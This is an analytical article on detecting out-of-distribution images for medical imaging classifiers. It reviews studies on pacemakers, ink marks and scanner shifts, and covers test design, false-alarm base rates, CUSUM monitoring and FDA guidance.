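A pacemaker should be easier to detect than most diseases because it is a bright metal object with sharp edges. Harry Anthony and Konstantinos Kamnitsas tested this in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They labelled half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand for pacemakers and other devices. They then trained classifiers to find fluid around the lungs on X-rays without devices, and used X-rays from the same hospital that showed pacemakers as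 OOD images.

| Detector | AUROC, ResNet-18 | AUROC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| MSP, three classifiers averaged | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD images | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance, usual layer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance, best layer | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Most people could spot a pacemaker on these films after seeing one example, but the detectors set up without OOD images did only slightly better than chance with either of two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16. This is probably because fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs, while a pacemaker usually sits near the collarbone, so a classifier can learn to detect fluid without representing the pacemaker. ODIN did much worse here than on Berger and colleagues' unseen diseases, even though Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on OOD images.

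It's unclear how much harm these misses would do. A pacemaker doesn't normally hide fluid at the bottom of the lungs, so the classifier may still have been right about many of the films. Anthony and Kamnitsas report how well the pacemakers could be detected, but not whether the diagnoses got worse.

### A darkened heart and red ink

Anthony and colleagues found that detectors usually catch an unfamiliar mark more easily when it looks like the part of the image that the classifier uses for its diagnosis. They tested 40 methods in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, some made from factory photographs of pills and metal nuts. They called this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

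Their chest experiment used a classifier trained to distinguish films showing an enlarged heart from films with no findings. Its training set was 5,213 CheXpert films without devices. The heart is a bright region on these films. They added a square covering 1% of the image at a random position on 1,282 other films and varied its brightness. The Mahalanobis distance, measured at the layer where it worked best, detected bright squares more easily than dark ones. AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest square to the darkest.

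The researchers then darkened the heart in the films while keeping its texture, and trained new classifiers. Dark squares were now easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC fell by an average of 4.28% from the darkest square to the brightest. The films all came from one hospital and the squares had the same size and range of brightness, so the reversal must come from the change to the heart. This is the study's clearest evidence for the effect, although the differences are modest and the experiment used only one kind of detector.

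The difference was much larger in photographs of skin. Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier to tell malignant from benign lesions, using images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The lesions are reddish brown on average. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for detecting images with red ink than for detecting images with black ink.

That figure comes from only 22 images with red ink. There were also only 22 with green ink, compared with 839 with black. Anthony and colleagues averaged the results over 25 trained models, and the difference between red and green ink was highly significant across those models. But retraining a model doesn't add images. If the few photographs with red or green ink were unusual in some other way, all 25 models could show the same misleading difference.

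The colour charts that doctors place beside a lesion provide a larger test, with 947 images of charts similar in colour to the lesions and 1,186 of charts in other colours. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.967 for the similarly coloured charts and 0.954 for the others. Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts to separate the effect of colour from other differences between the images. Turning the similarly coloured charts black lowered the AUROC to 0.938, while giving the others the average lesion colour raised it to 0.961. Colour therefore seems to have a real effect, but a much smaller one for charts than the ink result suggests.

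Across the ink and chart tests, AUROC averaged 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones with feature-based methods, and 1.5 points lower with methods based mainly on the classifier's output. Anthony and colleagues attribute the larger drop to colour differences lying along high-variance directions, to which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several methods, but not all. Random colour changes during training did not reliably help, and strong ones reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

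The missed ink can affect diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower on images with black ink. Purple, which counted as dissimilar, was by far the most common ink colour, with 1,481 images.

The comparisons depend on choices that a hospital couldn't make in advance. Anthony and colleagues picked the best setting for each kind of mark after seeing the results. At some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. They also set the boundary between similar and dissimilar colours separately for each benchmark. For the metal nuts, blue ink counted as similar at a colour distance of 40.9 and black ink as dissimilar at 45.1, with eight images of each. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.71 for the blue ink and 0.37 for the black, even though their colour distances were close.

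### Is a bigger difference easier to detect?

The terms near-OOD and far-OOD suggest that images become easier to detect as they differ more from the training data. Several results fit this. Cao and colleagues' detectors caught photographs but not unseen diseases, and in Berger and colleagues' tests the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.98 on images of house numbers to between 0.5 and 0.6 on unseen findings. When Anthony and Kamnitsas put grey squares on chest films, those covering 10% of the image were easier to detect than those covering 5%. Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts that covered at least 10% of the image because detectors found them almost perfectly, whatever their colour.

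The rule fails when a mark changes in appearance but not in size. A black chart differs more from a skin lesion than a red chart does, yet it is harder to detect. In the darkened heart images, the same square can become easier or harder to detect when only the training images change. The rule also fails on a larger scale in *OpenMIBOOD*'s surgical videos, where most methods did worse on the far-OOD images.

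"Distance" can mean different things. If it means distance in the detector's feature space, the rule holds by definition for a distance-based score, because the score rises with distance. But researchers choose test images by their medical category or by how different they look, and neither necessarily matches distance in feature space. A pacemaker is obvious to a person but may barely affect the features of a classifier trained to detect fluid.

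More unusual images are not always diagnosed less accurately. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on chest X-rays from four collections. They grouped X-rays with similar frequency spectra, which measure how much of an image is broad shapes and how much is fine detail. The classifiers' AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels. However, the researchers pooled all four collections before grouping the X-rays, so the groups may partly reflect differences between hospitals.

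Halimi and colleagues then looked within each of the three outside collections for films whose spectra fitted no large group. The classifiers were worse at identifying collapsed lung tissue and fluid around the lungs on these unusual films than on the rest in MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection, but better in PadChest. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the unusual films came from groups of fewer than ten. If the PadChest result is real, a detector that flagged films with unusual spectra would withhold some of the classifier's better answers there.

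## How should such a test be built and read for clinical use?

Researchers can change a detector's test result a great deal by tuning the detector on different images, preparing the images differently or changing the share that are OOD. A test is most useful to a hospital when the OOD images are of a kind not used for tuning and differ from the ID images in only one respect. The hospital then has to estimate how many alarms to expect, because a detector with 95% of its alarms correct in a test can have fewer than 2% correct in use.

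The table lists six choices that can make a test misleading, with a remedy for each.

| Choice | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning and testing on the same kind of OOD image | The detector may recognise only that kind | Keep some kinds out of the tuning entirely |
| A single OOD dataset | The result may depend on that dataset's quirks | Use several sources for each kind of shift |
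| Uneven preparation of the images | Blur or cropping may reveal the OOD images | Put all original files through the same steps |
| Different patients on the two sides | Age or illness may reveal the OOD images | Match patients, within one hospital if possible |
| A pretrained model and public test images | The model may have seen the test images | Test on unpublished or newer images |
| One average over all shifts | Easy images may hide failures on hard ones | Report each kind of shift separately |

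### Tuning on one kind of image and testing on another

Most detectors have settings, such as the threshold or the network layer, that developers often choose using some OOD images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that performance can vary significantly with the dataset used for tuning. They propose a tuning method that needs only the network's training data.

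Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, included one test in which the detector had to accept CT slices that cut across the body and flag slices running from head to foot. They trained their networks on labelled examples of both, then tested them on new slices of the same kinds. They acknowledge that this assumes developers know what the OOD images will be. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital that only wants to catch slices in the wrong plane. The detector caught about 98% of the wrong slices, but this result doesn't show how it would handle a slice of the head.

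*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* proposes avoiding this problem with three datasets: one of ID images, one of OOD images for setting up the detector, and one of different OOD images for testing it. The result from a single set of three can still be lucky or unlucky. A developer with five kinds of OOD image could tune on four and test on the fifth, repeating until each kind has been used for testing once. The worst of the five results would be as informative as the average.

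The variety of the tuning images also affects which detector looks best. Cao and colleagues suspect that their simple binary classifier did well partly because they set it up with three OOD datasets instead of one. In a smaller experiment, the gap between the four best detectors closed quickly as the researchers added datasets to the set-up.

Rankings of methods on everyday photographs may not hold for medical images either. Cao and colleagues found that the methods that worked best on medical images were almost the opposite of those that worked best on photographs in *A Less Biased Evaluation*. Both studies ran the same code for the methods they shared, and after an extensive search of the settings, Cao and colleagues attributed the difference to the data and tasks.

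### Images the model has already seen

As a precaution, Anthony and colleagues left models such as CLIP out of their comparison of 40 detectors, because the huge collections used to train them probably include the public test datasets or images with similar marks. They did not measure how much this overlap would have affected the results. The same concern applies to Ju and colleagues' study, in which Meta CLIP detected ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.99. Meta CLIP was trained on images from the web, and ImageNet's photographs also come from the web, so its training data may have included them.

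A hospital can avoid most of this risk by testing on its own unpublished images, or on images taken after the model's training data were collected. Removing exact copies from a public test set is less reliable, because the search can miss cropped or compressed copies.

The ID images can leak too if the test set contains near-copies of training images. Anthony and colleagues therefore put all of a patient's chest films in either the training set or the test set, and removed duplicate skin photographs. They note that image-generating models, which some detectors use, are known to memorise training images.

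### Making the two sides comparable

Two sets of images can have the same final size and still differ in how researchers prepared them. Suppose a team shrinks its ID films from 2,000 pixels across to 224 and enlarges its OOD films from 100 pixels to 224. The OOD films will be blurred, and a detector can pick them out by their blur alone. To prevent this, the team should start from original files of similar quality and crop, resize and compress them all in the same way. If one set exists only in poor quality, the team can degrade the other to match. It should also standardise both sets using the training images' average brightness, because correcting each set separately could remove a real difference between them.

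Testers can check the preparation by seeing whether very simple features separate the two sets. Zamzmi and colleagues tried average brightness, its spread and some measures of texture, and found that these could not distinguish chest X-rays from other medical images well enough under their method. In Frolova and colleagues' CT tests, brightness alone separated the sets almost perfectly, so a complex detector's high score on those scans would be weak evidence that it recognises diseases or body parts.

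Matching the patients takes more work. To test a change of machine, researchers would ideally compare films from two machines in one hospital, taken of patients of similar age, sex and health. PadChest makes at least part of this possible. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) varied the mix of films from PadChest's two makes of scanner, which account for 60% and 40% of the films.

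Even a well-matched test needs separate results for each kind of shift, because a good average can hide poor results on the hardest images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the average hid poor results on tumours imaged with the familiar scanner.

### Changing one thing with image editing

Matching can never make two groups of patients identical, but researchers can now edit a single feature of an existing X-ray. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *RadEdit* with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays and the accompanying reports or labels.

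1. Mark the region to change (the "edit mask") and the region to preserve (the "keep mask").
2. Add noise to the film, recording it so that the original can be recovered.
3. Remove the noise step by step, following a written instruction such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" inside the edit mask only.
4. After every step, restore the original content inside the keep mask.

Areas outside both masks may change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit. The keep mask is needed because the model has learned which features tend to occur together. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so when the model edits out the pneumothorax, it may remove the drain as well.

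In one experiment, Pérez-García and colleagues edited the pneumothorax out of images and kept the drain, which gave them more than 600 images of a drain without a pneumothorax. Their real test set had only 16, and such images made up 1% of the collection they used. A classifier trained on the original collection was 93% accurate on the ordinary test set but 18% accurate on the edited images, so it had evidently learned to treat the drain as a sign of pneumothorax.

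In another experiment, they trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive films from Valencia and negative ones from Boston. It was 99.1% accurate on new films from the same two sources. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 Valencia films, leaving the side markers and other traces of the source. Accuracy fell to 5.5% on these edited films because the classifier still classified nearly all of them as positive.

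Faulty editing could also cause such a fall, so Pérez-García and colleagues trained a second classifier on positive and negative films all from Valencia. It scored 74% on the original test films and 76% on the edited ones, which suggests that the edits removed most of what a classifier should look for. The comparable check for the drains was less clear, because a classifier trained to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it fell from 94% to 82%, and it is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to the classifier rather than the edits.

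These experiments tested classifiers and lung-segmentation models, not OOD detectors, but similar edits could help test a detector. Pérez-García and colleagues also added pacemakers to films of healthy lungs. A researcher could score each film before and after this edit, with the patient, hospital and machine unchanged. If the score rose, either the pacemaker or the editing must have caused it.

To tell these two apart, the researcher should also score control films that have been compressed and rebuilt without an edit. The software edits a compressed version of the film and then rebuilds the whole image, which may change the fine texture even in unedited areas. If the detector flags the control films as often as the films with pacemakers, it is responding to the software. Caetano and colleagues' detector might well do so, because it learns the fine texture of real images.

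Editing can't create every kind of shift. The model has to be able to interpret the written instruction and draw what it describes, so editing is poorly suited to simulating a truly new disease. Pérez-García and colleagues could not test how lung-outlining models perform on images with an enlarged heart, because enlarging the heart would also change the correct outline of the lungs. They also acknowledge that no method can guarantee an edit free of unwanted changes.

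### How many alarms are right?

Even a well-built test usually contains a far higher proportion of OOD images than a hospital would see. Suppose 10 of a hospital's next 10,000 images are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 OOD images and 499.5 of the 9,990 others, so fewer than 2% of its roughly 509 alarms will be correct.

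If π is the share of images that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of ID images that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this formula to the same detector, with d at 95% and f at 5%. The last row uses the rate found in PadChest for films recorded under the protocol for another body part, about one in 7,300.

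| OOD images in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (a balanced test) | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 500 | 0.3% |

AUROC would be the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how rare OOD images are. FPR95 doesn't help either, because it is measured with the detector flagging 5% of ordinary images, and these cause nearly all the false alarms here. A more useful measure would be the share of OOD images caught when the detector flags only one in 1,000 ordinary images. At that rate, about half of the alarms in the third row would be correct.

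A test would need about 3,000 ordinary films without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000.

Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on what staff must do about each one. If a radiographer only has to confirm that the image shows a chest, at perhaps ten seconds an image, checking all 509 alarms would take less than an hour and a half. Having a radiologist search each image for an unknown disease would take far more work, and staff who find that 98 in 100 alarms are false may stop looking carefully. Where a radiologist reads every film anyway, a false alarm may mean only that the film is read without the software's help.

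### One image or a changing stream

A detector that is poor at judging single images can still reveal that the incoming images have changed. Suppose a hospital takes 100 images a day, 0.5% of them OOD, and its detector catches 98.5% of those and wrongly flags 11.6% of the rest. It will raise about 12 alarms on an ordinary day. If the share of OOD images rises to 4%, it will raise about 15. One day with 15 alarms is weak evidence of a change, because the daily count varies by about three by chance. Over ten days, though, a total of 151 alarms instead of the usual 120 would be hard to attribute to chance.

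The two detection rates in this example come from the CT test by Zamzmi and colleagues. They used statistical process control, a method from factories that uses measurements of a product to detect changes in the process that makes it. They calculated the cosine similarity between each image's features and the average features of the training images, and flagged an image if the result was more than three standard deviations from the usual value. The table shows their results for single images.

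| ID images | OOD images | OOD images caught | ID images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in other planes | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| Chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| NIH chest X-rays | PadChest X-rays | 85.2% | 82.6% |

For the chest tests, the researchers trained the network only to tell healthy films from abnormal ones, so it had no examples of the OOD images. At the base rate used above, the detector in the second row would raise about 100 alarms in 10,000 images, ten of them correct.

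The same detector with the same limits should accept the same share of the same kind of adult film, whatever the OOD images are. In the last column, that share fell from 99% to 85% and 83%, so the detector, its limits or the ID films must have differed between the tests. Limits of three standard deviations would also take in 99.7% of ordinary images if the similarities followed a normal distribution, so these limits were much less reliable than their name suggests.

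To monitor a stream, Zamzmi and colleagues averaged the scores of each day's images and compared two kinds of chart. The first flags a day whose average is more than three standard deviations from normal. The second, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), adds up smaller differences over time. If x_i is the average on day i, μ the usual average and k a small allowance for chance, then the running total for upward changes is

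S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

A second total tracks downward changes, and the chart raises an alarm when either total is further than a limit h from zero. Common choices are 0.5 standard deviations for k and 4 for h. Suppose a new fault raises the daily average by 1.5 standard deviations. The first chart will miss it on most days, because 1.5 is well below its limit of 3. The CUSUM total grows by about 1 a day and passes 4 on the fifth day.

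The researchers simulated 60 days with 100 images each. For the first 30 days, up to 1% of each day's images were OOD. From day 31, the share rose to 3–5% for the CT slices and 2–4% for the chest X-rays. On the CT slices, the first chart raised an alarm on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits. CUSUM detected the change after two days on the CT slices and on the day it happened on the chest X-rays. It also quickly detected a rise in children's films to 3–5%, but it had raised false alarms before the change.

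The comparison may understate how well the first chart can perform. Zamzmi and colleagues appear to have used the same limits for daily averages as for single images. The average of 100 independent scores varies a tenth as much as a single score, so limits calculated for averages would be much narrower and might have caught the change more reliably.

A simulated stream is also simpler than a real one. The OOD images began on a chosen day and arrived at a chosen rate, whereas a hospital's mix of patients may change with the season or the day of the week. Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to use images with real dates from several hospitals. They did not study what a hospital should do after an alarm.

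### Finding out what has changed

How a hospital should respond to an alarm depends on the cause. If a disease has become more common but looks the same as before (prevalence shift), it may only need to adjust how it converts the classifier's outputs into probabilities. If a new scanner has changed the images (covariate shift), the same adjustment could make the probabilities worse. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore developed a way to distinguish prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two.

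(Their formula for prevalence shift keeps p(y|x) fixed, which can't be quite right, because a doubtful film is more likely to show pneumonia when more patients have it. What stays the same is p(x|y), the appearance of films with and without the disease.)

The method compares the new images with a reference set from the data used to validate the classifier. It does not need diagnoses for the new images.

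1. Compare the classifier's outputs on the two sets, and separately compare the images' features. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
2. If there is a difference, use the classifier's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new images.
3. Resample the reference set so that the disease is equally common in it.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, report a prevalence shift.
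5. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift. Compare the outputs again, and if a difference found in step 1 has now disappeared, report a mixture of both.

For example, suppose 10% of the reference films show pneumonia and the estimate for the new films is 30%. Step 3 draws a new reference set in which 30% of the films show pneumonia. If the new films still look different from it, the higher rate of pneumonia can't be the whole explanation.

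The researchers tested this on two sets of chest X-rays, on mammograms from six scanners at a US centre, and on retinal photographs combined from three public collections. They created the shifts by changing the share of images that showed a disease, came from women, or came from a particular scanner or collection, and repeated each test 200 times. The chest tests compared 100 to 1,000 new images with 2,000 reference images.

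The outputs and the features detected different changes. The outputs worked best for detecting changes in prevalence, but detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women on the chest films. With 250 mammogram examinations, the outputs detected only 25% of the scanner changes, while most kinds of features detected at least 80%. A network trained without labels on ImageNet photographs supplied some of the best features, sometimes better than those of a network trained on the same type of medical image. It also avoids one of the leakage problems because it has not been trained on medical images.

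The table shows how often the method named the right kind of shift, averaged over shifts of different sizes.

| Shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, all datasets | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence, all datasets | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or collection | 500 (1,000 mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and sex, RSNA chest films | 1,000 | 97% |
| Prevalence and sex, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
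| Prevalence and scanner, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Prevalence and scanner, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Prevalence and collection, retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |

Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that 500 new images are enough for accuracy above 80% across all shifts and datasets, but in their own results for mixed shifts, three of the five averages are below 80% even with 1,000 images. Mixed shifts are probably the most common kind in practice, because a new hospital tends to have both different machines and different patients.

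The method also raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and somewhat more often on the mammograms. A hospital that ran it every week would expect two or three false alarms a year, which seems manageable. The method can't distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner, so the researchers suggest also tracking recorded information such as age and sex. It can't report an unseen disease, and it would probably not detect a few patients with one among 1,000 others.

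### What regulators ask for

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what developers should submit when they seek permission to sell medical software that uses AI. It is a draft, its recommendations are not binding, and the FDA's web page still marked it as a draft in July 2026. Several of its recommendations concern inputs outside the range for which a developer has designed the software:

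- The labelling should list the compatible machines, or their specifications, and the acceptable ways of taking the images.
- Developers should assess how well the model copes with reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk justifies it.
- They should report performance separately for groups that include different hospitals and makes of equipment.
- They should keep the test data hidden from the people who develop the model, to prevent "opportunistic tweaking".
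- Once the software is in use, they should monitor changes in its inputs as well as in its performance.

A developer could follow all five without building a detector that judges individual images. A hospital can use a list of compatible machines to decide which images to send, and software can check the machine recorded in each file. But these checks wouldn't catch a knee X-ray labelled "chest" in its file, or ink on a photograph of skin. The FDA also recommends considering how well the user and the software perform together, which for an OOD detector would include how staff respond after many false alarms.

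Anthony and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and FDA guidance as highlighting the need for systems to handle OOD inputs. The version of the Act that became law in 2024 differs from the proposal, so developers can't rely on the proposal's wording to determine their duties.

Neither Zamzmi and colleagues nor Roschewitz and colleagues followed a detector in use at a hospital. A hospital could get its own figures by running one silently beside the classifier for a few months while staff checked every alarm. That would show how many alarms were right, but not how many OOD images the detector had missed. In the base-rate example, only about one in 19,000 unflagged images is OOD, so staff who checked a random sample of them would probably find none. Staff could instead add known OOD images to the silent run, such as old knee films relabelled as chest films,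 and count how many the detector caught.
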